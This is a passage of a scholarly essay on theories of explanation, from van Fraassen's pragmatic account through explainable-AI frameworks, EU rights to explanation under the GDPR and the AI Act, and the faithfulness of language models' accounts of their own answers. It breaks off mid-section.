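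### A why-question has three parts

For Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, this whole approach goes wrong at the start by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. An explanation is an answer, he argues, and nobody can tell whether something is an answer without knowing the question. People can also use the same words to ask different questions. In his theory, three things determine which why-question someone is asking:

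- the topic, which is the fact the person wants explained;
- the contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- the relevance relation, which is the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives.

Suppose a short circuit in a power station warps a metal conductor, and someone asks why the conductor is warped. She may want to know why this conductor warped and another did not, or why this one warped instead of keeping its shape. She may want the events that led to the warping, such as someone closing the wrong switch. If she already knows those, she may want the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. Or she may think the conductor is meant to be curved and want to know what the curve is for. Similarly, "Because the heart pumps it" and "To bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers to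 "Why does the blood circulate?", depending on the kind of reason the person asking wants.

The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" shows how the contrast class works. With the stress on "Adam", it means "Why did Adam, rather than someone else, eat it?" With the stress on "apple", it means "Why did he eat an apple rather than a pear?" It could also mean "Why did he eat it instead of refusing it?" That Eve offered him an apple helps to explain why he didn't eat a pear. His hunger doesn't explain that, since a pear would have been just as filling, but it may well explain why he didn't refuse. Van Fraassen points out that the relevance relation can change along with the contrast. Someone may want to know about the circumstances when asking why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but about his motives when asking why he didn't refuse it.

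Van Fraassen then defines a direct answer as one that gives exactly the information the question requests. "P because A" is a direct answer if P, the topic, is true, every other member of the contrast class is false, A is true, and A has the required connection to P and its alternatives. The word "because" signals only that A has this connection. If you ask van Fraassen why he got up at seven, he may say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". But if he thinks you are asking for his motive, he will say there was no real reason. He may still mention the clatter, but he won't introduce it with "because".

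Sometimes the right response to a why-question is to reject it. According to van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if what people accept in the conversation implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every relevant answer. This helps with cases that were difficult for Hempel. Doctors can explain why John has paresis and his brothers don't by pointing out that only he had syphilis. They can't yet explain why John has it and other people with syphilis don't, though they may hope to find out. If someone asks why a uranium atom decayed at this moment and not a moment later, physicists who think nothing determined the moment will reject the question.

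If van Fraassen is right, "explains" depends on context much as contextualists think "understands" does. But whether "because A" is a direct answer depends on the question's topic, contrast class and relevance relation. Once these are stated, who asked doesn't affect whether the answer is direct, though it can still affect how good the answer is.

### Which answer is better?

Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by three criteria. The first is how likely it is to be true, given what people accept. The second is how far it favours the topic over the alternatives. To judge this, people have to set aside their knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise no answer could make it more probable. The third is how the answer compares with others that someone could have given.

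An answer can favour the topic even if it makes the topic less probable. In van Fraassen's example, the topic and nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099, and the remaining alternatives are all very improbable. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and each rival's to less than 0.001, so the topic now stands out from everything else in the contrast class.

One answer can also make another irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men because women more often apply to departments with lower admission rates. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. If someone asks why the university did not admit Janet, "Because she is a woman" seems relevant until we learn that she applied to study history. Once we know her department, her sex does not change the probability that the university rejected her. Her choice of department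 "screens off" her sex and is the better answer.

Van Fraassen is less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest, and he offers no formula for combining the three standards. Harding and colleagues object to two of its consequences. If likelier answers are better, people should prefer to cite ordinary causes. But experiments show that when two causes were both necessary, people tend to cite the more unusual one, such as the spark rather than the oxygen when explaining a fire. If an answer is better when it screens off another, people should always prefer the later of two causes in a chain, but some experiments suggest that they prefer the earlier one.

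### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen uses a story to argue that even the flagpole's shadow could explain its height. The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, and complains about the length of a tower's shadow, which is approaching and could make the terrace chilly. The Chevalier replies that he put up the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made it 175 feet high. The length of the shadow follows from the tower's height, the path of the sun and the laws of trigonometry.

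That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had madly loved. He vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. The housemaid's story seems to explain the height of the tower by the length of its shadow, which reverses the Chevalier's explanation. Van Fraassen concludes that the asymmetry in the flagpole example comes from the questions people usually ask, and that a different context can reverse it.

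The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an obvious reply, made by several critics, that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself doesn't. This seems right, because if a neighbour had planted trees that kept the shadow off the terrace from the first evening, the vow would still explain why the tower was so high. The story does show that "because the shadow had to reach the terrace" can be a good answer to a question about a tower's height. But that answer gives the tower's purpose, and the direction of causation is the same in both versions.

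Someone who accepts Hempel's or Salmon's model can agree that people's interests determine which fact they want explained, including what they contrast it with. Some people want to know about the tower and others about the tea. Interests would be a problem for either model only if they also determined whether one thing explained another once the fact to be explained was fully specified. Van Fraassen needs the relevance relation to show that they do.

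### Can any truth explain any other?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on what the relevance relation can be. If they are right, we can take any two truths, such as that Ottawa is in Canada and that the copper and water reached 22.5°C, and define a relation that holds only between them. For someone whose question involves this relation, "because Ottawa is in Canada" is the only direct answer to "Why did they reach 22.5°C?"

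Kitcher and Salmon's own example is less artificial. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets on that day would then be an answer. They think we should reject the question, because according to modern science there is no such influence.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen would reject it too. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context then selects from the scientifically relevant factors. So there are two limits, and only the second depends on the questioner's interests. Lloyd and Anderson describe three people looking at a study in which only one of a group of patients developed lung cancer. Bill asks what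 in the patients' smoking histories explains this. Jane, who accepts a theory on which smoking matters, answers that the patient with cancer smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick thinks smoking is irrelevant, but only because his tarot reader said so. That gives him no right to reject Bill's question, and he can say at most that he doesn't know the answer.

This reply deals with the Ottawa example and with astrology, but it makes relevance depend on what scientists currently accept. Lloyd and Anderson agree that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. An ontic theorist would say that this person is reasonable but still wrong about what could explain Kennedy's death. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can find out which relations are objective only by consulting the best available theories, so in practice the two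 sides will accept and reject the same explanations. That may be true, but they could still disagree about whether a past explanation was correct. On van Fraassen's view, Newton's theory explained the tides even though it is false. An ontic theorist has to say that Newton explained them only to the extent that he described their real causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further worry about van Fraassen's theory. Scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains a particular phenomenon. If a scientific explanation only has to use accepted science and a relevance relation that scientists approve of, van Fraassen's theory can't help them settle the dispute. He can answer that no theory of explanation can do better. Kitcher and Salmon think he faces a dilemma. Anything can explain anything if he sets no limit on what counts as relevant, but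 if he sets one, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe. He would reject that, because he holds that science aims only at theories that are correct about observable things.

### One set of causes, several good answers

Anyone who doesn't share van Fraassen's view of science has a simpler solution, which is to require every explanation to cite something on which the topic really depends and let context choose among those things. Harding and colleagues apply this approach to an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. A man dies in a road accident. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a city planner as the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen took this to show that the relevance relation changes from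 one speaker to the next. Harding and colleagues reply that all four speakers describe parts of the same network of causes.

They add that the audience matters more than the speaker's profession. We naturally imagine the barrister talking to a jury and the carriage-builder to engineers designing the next model. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's internal injuries would be unhelpful.

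Without a limit of this kind, explanations are hard to separate from other useful information. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that an explanation makes a fact less surprising, given what the listener already knew. But someone might know what birth control pills do and not know that men can't become pregnant. Hearing that John Jones takes the pills would make her less surprised that he isn't pregnant. The pills still don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because that doesn't depend on them.

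But the limit is too strict if it allows only causes. Nobody can divide seventeen chairs equally between two rooms, and the explanation is that seventeen is odd, which isn't a cause. Harding and colleagues say only that the dependence is typically causal, which allows for such cases. Answers about function are harder to fit within the limit. "To bring oxygen to the tissues" may be short for an account of how circulation evolved, but people gave that answer long before anyone knew about evolution. A defender of the limit has to say either that the answer described a real dependence those people didn't know about, or that it wasn't yet an explanation.

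### Explaining as something a person does

Peter Achinstein's 1983 book *The Nature of Explanation* starts from the act of explaining rather than the answer given. On his account, a speaker explains something if she says words that she believes correctly answer a question about it, and says them in order to make it understandable to her audience by getting them to know that the answer is correct. Whether she is explaining therefore depends on her intention as well as her words. "You left the gate open" can explain to someone why his dog is missing, or it can simply blame him.

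Achinstein requires an explainer to intend that the audience understand, but not to succeed. Nyrup and Robinson do require success, because for them explaining means giving an audience understanding. If Jon gives a correct lecture to students who aren't listening, he has explained the subject on Achinstein's account but not on theirs. Requiring an intention also creates an obvious difficulty for explanations that AI systems write. Achinstein also distinguishes a correct explanation from a good one. An explanation's correctness depends on whether its answer is true, while how good it is also depends on what the audience already understands and wants to know. He doubts that any single set of standards for a good explanation applies to every audience.

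### Why is Alice so tanned?

Harding and colleagues show how a good answer depends on the listener, using an example adapted from Gärdenfors. Bob sees that his friend Alice is very tanned after a work trip and asks why. She says, "I was just in Rome!" Bob knows that she would have a tan if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else had caused it, such as a visit to a tanning salon. Since he can see the tan, five combinations of these three conditions are possible.

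| Was Alice in Rome? | Was Rome sunny? | Did she go to a salon? | Is she tanned because she was in Rome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last situation, she would have had a tan even without the trip, but Harding and colleagues count both the trip and the salon as causes.

Suppose Bob considers all five situations equally likely. Rome was sunny in three of them, so for him the probability that it was sunny is 0.6. Alice's answer means that being in Rome caused the tan, which is true in only two of the situations. Rome was sunny in both, so the probability that it was sunny rises to 1, although she didn't mention the weather. The probability that she went to a salon falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

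If Alice had mentioned her trip without giving it as a reason, three situations would remain instead of two, and the probability that Rome was sunny would be only 2/3. From her actual answer, Bob might also reasonably infer that the situation without the salon is the more likely of the two, because she would probably have mentioned a salon if she had been to one.

Suppose Alice was in Rome, it was sunny, and she didn't go to a salon. These facts and her answer stay the same, but what Bob learns from her answer depends on what he already knew.

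| What Bob knows besides the tan | Possible situations before her answer | Possible situations after it | What he learns for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | She was in Rome and it was sunny |
| She was in Rome | 3 | 2 | It was sunny |
| Rome was sunny | 3 | 2 | She was in Rome |
| She was in Rome and it was sunny | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

If Bob already knows about the trip and the weather, "because I was in Rome" is true but useless to him. He may still be wondering about the salon, in which case "it was only the sun" would be a better answer. If he has heard a false report that it rained in Rome all week, her answer fits none of the situations he considers possible, and she will have to correct the report before her answer can explain anything to him. The best answer is different in each case, even though the tan has the same causes.

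### Information and usefulness

Two listeners who know the same things may still need different answers because they have different decisions to make. In another example from Harding and colleagues, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not how they relate to the fire. He thinks it equally likely that the thatch alone caused it, that the drought alone did, that both were necessary, or that either would have been enough. In fact, both were necessary. Telling him "because the roof was thatched" rules out the drought alone, and "because there was a drought" rules out the thatch alone. Each answer leaves him with three possibilities, so the two are equally informative.

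But Bob's own house has a thatched roof, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Harding and colleagues give replacing it a value of 0 and keeping it a value of −1 if thatch can cause fires and +1 if it cannot. After the answer about the roof, keeping the thatch is worth −1 to him. After the answer about the drought, it is worth −1/3 on average, because he still thinks the thatch may be harmless. Replacing the roof is the better choice either way, but the difference in value is larger after the answer about the roof, and in the model, people choose the better option more reliably when the difference is larger. If Bob were instead wondering whether to move to a less dry area, the answer about the drought would help him more.

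Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the expected outcome of the listener's decisions, which need not be practical. They suggest that a speaker who doesn't know why someone is asking should choose the information that would best help that person change the outcome in a range of similar situations.

This measure explains why it is usually better to tell people something new, but it allows exceptions. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. He asks Alice, who has time to mention only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew this, but Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. He can therefore infer that it did not, and that he should apologise only for being late.

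If we measure explanations by their usefulness, the best explanation for a listener with strange beliefs or goals may lack qualities that philosophers usually value, such as simplicity or generality. Harding and colleagues accept this drawback. Strevens would probably say that they have described good communication, not explanation. Their own model partly supports him, because it takes the causes as given before anyone speaks.

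But nobody can list every cause of an event, so any explanation a person gives has to leave most of them out. Strevens has a rule for this that does not depend on the audience. He starts from a set of causes that together guarantee the event and removes everything he can without losing the guarantee. For Alice's tan, this leaves the trip and the sunshine. That is a reasonable answer to what explains the tan, but Alice can't use it to decide which of the two to mention to a friend who already knows she was in Rome.

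## When has an AI system's decision been explained, and to whom?

Someone explaining their tan has to decide which causes to mention. Someone explaining an AI system's decision has to do the same, but may have far more causes to choose from, because some systems calculate a result from thousands of inputs. The audience is often more varied too. A doctor, a patient, a regulator and an engineer may all ask why a system produced a particular result.

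Many people now say that AI systems should be explainable. Nyrup and Robinson cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 73 of which contain a principle of transparency, which covers explainability. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that such demands are ambiguous because there are many types of explanation with different standards. For example, exposing a model's inner mechanisms differs from making its output understandable. Nyrup and Robinson accept that explanations vary but think one definition can cover them.

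### The definition and its four questions

On their definition of explainability, a phenomenon P is explainable in a conversation C by an explainer S to an audience A to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw the inferences about P that the purposes at issue in C call for.

In Nyrup and Robinson's account, the thing being explained can be a system, a model or a single prediction. The explainer can be a person, with or without software that extracts information from the model, or a program that generates explanations automatically. Nyrup and Robinson see no well-defined sense in which one system is more explainable than another until someone specifies an audience and a purpose. They judge an explanation by what it would do for people who pay attention and make an effort, so an explanation can be good even if its actual audience ignores it.

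They call this approach Explanatory Pragmatism, and they suggest asking four questions about any claim that a system is or isn't explainable:

- Who is the audience, and for what purposes do they need an explanation?
- What inferences must they be able to draw to achieve those purposes?
- What information do they need in order to draw those inferences competently?
- Who is supposed to give them this information?

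Suppose a system prints out its reasons for raising a patient's insulin dose, and a nurse wants the patient to be able to notice when a dose is wrong for her. The patient must then be able to infer, for instance, that the dose will be too high on a day when she skips lunch. To do so, she needs to know that the system assumes she eats three meals a day, which either the nurse or the system could tell her. If the printout includes this assumption among forty other numbers and she can't find it, the printout hasn't explained the dose to her for this purpose.

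The questions can also show that an explanation is unnecessary. Nyrup and Robinson describe a tool that Sendak and colleagues built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians who used it were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

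### Why information about the system may not be enough

Familiar obstacles can make a system hard to explain: a company may keep the relevant information secret, the audience may not know the technical vocabulary, or the model may be too complex for anyone to reason about in the time available. Nyrup and Robinson add two others that can remain even when the model is simple and its developers are completely open about it.

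Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic congestion at a junction from camera images. Its engineers discover that it follows a very simple rule: the more activity in a certain group of pixels, the more likely congestion becomes. If those pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule doesn't correspond to anything people recognise in the city, and knowing it doesn't help them understand why the predictions are good. They call this a lack of semantic mapping.

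If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, a traffic planner can see why the rule works. She can also work out that it may stop working if roadworks divert that road's traffic away from the junction. But suppose the pixels show a car park in another part of the city. She knows what the system is responding to, but not how activity in the car park could be connected with congestion at the junction. She lacks domain knowledge, in this case about traffic, and more details of the system would not provide it.

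A system can become more explainable because its audience has learned more about the world, even if nobody has changed the system or disclosed anything new about it. This suggests that explainability is a relation between the software and the people who need to reason about it, rather than a property of the software alone.

### A model that predicts recovery from a coma

Nyrup and Robinson test their approach on a model that Song and colleagues developed at a military hospital in Beijing. From a scan of brain activity and a few clinical details, the model predicts whether a patient with a disorder of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It also predicts how many points the patient will reach on a 23-point scale that doctors use to rate consciousness. It was 88% accurate on outside data, some of it from a hospital in Guangzhou. Eight patients regained consciousness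 although doctors had scored them below 7, the legal threshold for a family to withdraw life support. The model had correctly predicted recovery for seven of them.

Song and colleagues wrote that the model "has good interpretability" and could "reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors". They had good reasons to call it simple. It is a linear function of nine inputs, so it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A given change in one input therefore always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other inputs are. Song and colleagues also estimated how much each input mattered. Neuroscientists already talk about the inputs, such as the patient's age, the cause of the injury, and activity in particular brain networks or connections between them. Earlier studies had linked some of these brain areas to disorders of consciousness.

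The model has low complexity, a good semantic mapping and some connection with existing domain knowledge. To assess whether these properties are enough to explain it, Nyrup and Robinson consider three purposes for which scientists and physicians might need an explanation. Reassurance is a poor test, since people can feel reassured by an explanation that doesn't help them judge anything.

To use the model in further research, scientists need to compare its correlations with other findings and work out what those correlations imply for theories of consciousness. This is fairly easy because the model is a weighted sum of nine familiar inputs, so Nyrup and Robinson consider it highly explainable for this purpose. A perfect fit with existing concepts might even be a disadvantage, because researchers often use machine learning to find unexpected correlations. But they could hardly make sense of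 a correlation that they couldn't relate to anything already known.

A physician has to decide whether another hospital should start using the model at once or wait for new tests. The patients there differ from those in the study in genes, age and living conditions, so she can't infer from the 88% figure how accurate the model will be for them. She needs to know why the correlations held in the original patients and whether the same causes are present in the new ones.

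Neuroscientists can't tell her enough, because they still dispute the meaning of one of the most important predictors, activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain areas. Childhood poverty, meditation, depression, antidepressants and inflammation can all affect the normal level of this activity, and may also affect it after a brain injury. If these factors are more common at the new hospital, the model's predictions could be wrong.

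Nyrup and Robinson add that a model can perform poorly for a particular group even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose 20 of 100 patients take antidepressants. If the model is right about only 14 of these 20 but 74 of the other 80, its overall accuracy is still 88%, but its accuracy for patients on antidepressants is only 70%. The physician can at least identify such risks, because she knows what the inputs represent. Nyrup and Robinson therefore call the model partly explainable for this purpose. Whether that is enough to justify using it depends on the other risks and benefits.

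A doctor who already uses the model has to combine its prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. One patient has a predicted score of 18 but tests negative, while another has a score of 13 and tests positive. Which patient should have priority for treatment depends partly on whether the enzyme and the brain activity are separate signs of recovery.

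An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all such patients recover, that a positive prediction is four times as common among those who recover as among those who don't, and that a positive blood test is three times as common. If the two results are independent within each group, a patient with both has odds of recovery of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. But if the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme, so that the blood test adds no information to the model's prediction, the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

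Doctors could measure how far two test results overlap, but doing this for every combination of tests would soon become impossible. They don't yet know enough about the biology to estimate which results are likely to overlap. Some clinicians also think that weighing evidence takes judgement that people acquire only through practice. In the sepsis project, two specially trained nurses monitored the model and translated its outputs into actions for the doctors, using experience that a written explanation could not have replaced.

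Nyrup and Robinson find that the model is not fully explainable for either deployment or clinical reasoning because domain knowledge is missing, though the missing knowledge is different in each case. Song and colleagues' claim is plausible for the scientists they mention but much weaker for the physicians, because the physicians already understood the formula and a simpler one would not help them.

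### Whose purposes count?

Others had already made explainability depend on the audience. According to Nyrup and Robinson, Besold and Uckelman require an explanation to satisfy the user's "subjective epistemic longing" by helping her learn what she wants to know. Tomsett and colleagues start from the roles that people have in relation to a system, such as creating it, examining it, operating it or being the subject of its decisions. Each role comes with goals that determine what kind of explanation someone needs.

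Zednik argues that people in different roles need answers to different questions about an AI system. Operators need to know what the system does, meaning which inputs lead to which outputs. People subject to its decisions need to know why its outputs are appropriate, meaning which correlations in the world make those outputs reliable.

Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, as they do with Mo and his fridge. This matters when an audience wants less than it ought to have. A busy physician may want only to hear that the model is accurate, while a patients' group insists that she be able to tell when it isn't. A single accuracy figure makes the model explainable to her if her wants set the standard, but not if the patients' group is the one discussing it. The patient in the coma prediction is unconscious and presumably wants no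 explanation, yet people can still sensibly discuss what someone should be able to find out on her behalf.

The difference from the role-based accounts is smaller. Deciding whether to buy a model and using it at the bedside are arguably different roles, so Tomsett and colleagues could also say that a physician needs different explanations for each. If we define a role by what its holder ought to be able to do, as Zednik seems to with his questions, the role already contains a judgement about which purposes matter. Nyrup and Robinson make people state this judgement, which is an advantage because a list of roles can leave it hidden. Two people may agree that someone is an operator but disagree about what operators should be able to do.

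Starting from the speaker also has a drawback. If the only people in the conversation are a vendor and a hospital manager who care only about passing an inspection, they can correctly call a system explainable even if no patient could learn anything useful about it. Nyrup and Robinson don't claim that their framework prevents this. It is neutral about which purposes people should have, and they expect critics to challenge the vendor's purpose with ethical arguments. But critics can do this only if the vendor discloses that purpose, and calling the system "explainable" in a brochure doesn't disclose it.

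### Could the stars explain a prognosis?

If any purpose is allowed, almost any information might count as an explanation. Nyrup and Robinson raise this objection to their own view, using an example about astrology adapted from Kitcher and Salmon. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and her relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Suppose the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about her illness, true or not. Information about the stars' supposed influence on her condition could serve this purpose very well, so it would be a good explanation by Nyrup and Robinson's definition.

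Nyrup and Robinson accept this conclusion but deny that it is a serious problem. The astrological story would be a good explanation only where coherence is all that anyone wants, which is rare. If the relatives' story should also be accurate, information about the stars is no use, because the stars don't affect comas and the model doesn't take them into account. Even when coherence is the only aim, a critic can object to the aim. Doctors have a duty to be truthful with patients, and giving the relatives only a coherent story could be paternalistic or manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this is a stronger criticism than saying that astrology never explains anything. They also leave open the possibility that a meaningful story may sometimes matter more than accuracy, for instance at the end of a patient's life.

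The reply is reasonable as a guide to what doctors should say, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. The relatives asked why the system made its prediction. The astrologer gives them a story about the patient, but they still have no idea what led to the prediction, so the explanation has failed whether or not anyone has treated them badly. Nyrup and Robinson could have answered more strictly by using their own definition, which requires inferences about the phenomenon in question. If that phenomenon is the system's prediction, the relatives are no better able to reason about it. The astrologer's information meets the definition only if we change the topic from the prediction to the illness, and then require only a coherent story about the illness.

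But requiring explanations to be strictly true would exclude too much. A developer's simple rule for a complex model may hold for most patients without being exactly true, and it may still help a doctor predict what the model will do. Paez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that work on explainable AI should start from what it means for the people concerned to understand a model, and that this allows the demand that explanations be true to be relaxed. The simplified rule and the horoscope are both false, but only the rule matches how the model behaves for most patients, however comforting the relatives find either of them.

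### The 2026 revision

The 2022 definition describes explaining as a transfer of information from the explainer to the audience. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) instead describe it as an interaction. They draw on Activity Theory, which studies what people do by looking at their goals, their tools and the setting in which they work together. They apply the revised framework to feature attribution (methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a result), the design of an interface, and classroom lessons about AI.

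The new picture can treat learning by using a system as part of explaining, whereas the transfer picture treats it as an addition to explanation. The earlier version already acknowledged this kind of learning. Nurses in the sepsis project learned to interpret the model by working with it, and Nyrup and Robinson expected clinicians to discover new gaps in their understanding as they gained experience. Similarly, a patient who changes the number of meals in the insulin system and sees the recommended dose fall may learn what she needs without anyone telling her a rule.

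Nyrup and colleagues also argue that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness (how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did). This seems to give the participants' goals more weight than they had in 2022, when they mattered only if the participants were the ones discussing the system. This emphasis suits a classroom, where teachers and pupils can work out together what they want to learn. It is less helpful when the participants' goals conflict, as those of a lender and a rejected applicant often do.

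### What a court accepts as an explanation

In such cases the law, rather than either party, can determine who an explanation is for and what purpose it must serve. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

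The court held that the main purpose of this right is to enable someone to express her point of view on the decision and contest it. She is therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because CK could not readily understand either. The company can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

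Suppose the company wrote that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could check whether it had the correct date and object that a recent move has little to do with whether she can pay €10 a month. An expert might have been able to work out the same thing from the formula, but CK is the person who has the right to an explanation.

The judgment fits Explanatory Pragmatism well in one respect. The standard for an explanation comes from a purpose that lawmakers chose, rather than from what CK or the company wanted, and the inferences CK needs are those that would help her contest the refusal. The words "actually applied" add a requirement that Nyrup and Robinson leave to the context. An explanation must describe how the company assessed CK, even if a different account would satisfy her completely. "Equal weighting" fails this requirement if,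 as the Austrian court suspected, the profile behind the refusal was different from the one she received. The company would then have to explain the difference.

Concise explanations are hard to check, however. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had said that CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could verify what the company told her. The Court of Justice of the EU did not make such a list the general standard. A company that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or court dealing with the case, which decides how much the person may see. A judge's expert may need the formula even if it explains nothing to CK.

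### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to an explanation when an AI system played a part. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system rather than the company that built it, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text.

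A general description of how the system works would not meet this standard, because it leaves out the decision about her. A correct account of the system's score would also fall short if an official then overrode the score or combined it with an interview, since she is entitled to know what part the system played. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, Article 86 is not limited to decisions that a machine makes alone. It does not expressly mention contesting the decision, though that is an obvious use for the explanation.

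The right in Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the list includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that these limits may leave the right secondary to the GDPR.

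Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended timetable reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It also largely exempts systems on the market before then unless their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The right is therefore in force but probably has little practical effect yet.

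Neither right would help the relatives of a patient in a coma much. The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not apply if a doctor makes the final decision after considering the model's prediction among other evidence. Article 86 covers only systems on a specific list, which does not include a model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The relatives would have to rely on medical ethics and national law for an explanation.

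## When an AI system produces an explanation, has it explained anything?

The EU rules put the duty to explain on an organisation, but a language model can write explanations itself. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot why her ankles have swollen since she started taking amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot answers that the drug widens small arteries more than small veins, which raises the pressure in the tiny vessels between them and pushes fluid into the tissue.

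Someone who says that the chatbot explained the swelling might mean that its text is correct, that the patient now understands why her ankles swelled, or that the chatbot itself understands why. The text could be correct but too technical for her, or false and still satisfy her completely. A printed leaflet could have told her the same thing without understanding drugs, but a pharmacist who did understand them presumably wrote the leaflet, while there may be no such person behind the chatbot's text.

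| Whose theory | Must the text be correct? | Must the audience understand? | Must the author understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel, Salmon, Craver | Yes | No | No |
| Van Fraassen | Yes, to be a direct answer | No | No |
| Achinstein | No, but the author must believe it is | No, but the author must intend this | No |
| Nyrup and Robinson | As far as the purpose requires | Yes | No |

None of these theories requires the author to understand the subject. Achinstein's comes closest because it requires the explainer to have beliefs and intentions. Someone who thinks chatbots have neither would have to say that this one gave the patient an explanation without explaining anything. On the other theories, only the text and its reader matter, so the answer depends largely on what the text is supposed to explain.

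### A model's account of its own answer

Suppose the chatbot also advises the patient to ask her doctor about changing drugs, and she asks why it gave that advice. It might repeat what it said about arteries. This explanation is correct about her swelling, but the advice may have had a different cause, such as a phrase in her message that often comes before such advice in the model's training text.

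An account of a model's own answer is faithful if it gives the real causes of that answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an account seems or how closely it resembles human reasoning. Plausibility depends on the audience. An account full of medical terms may convince a patient, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is bad. Faithfulness does not depend on the audience, because the answer has the same causes whoever reads the account.

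Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that models' accounts are faithful. A model produces the account by the same process as the answer, with no separate access to how that process worked, and asking for an account can change the answer. Faithfulness is also hard to check because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, researchers have no list of the true causes to compare an account with, and the size of the models and the secrecy around many of them rule out most direct inspection.

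Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, which is easier to observe. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, said whether he had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a patient from the same data who differed in one or two features, such as age. A second model predicted the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Five models acted as predictors, some of which were also among the 18.

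The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

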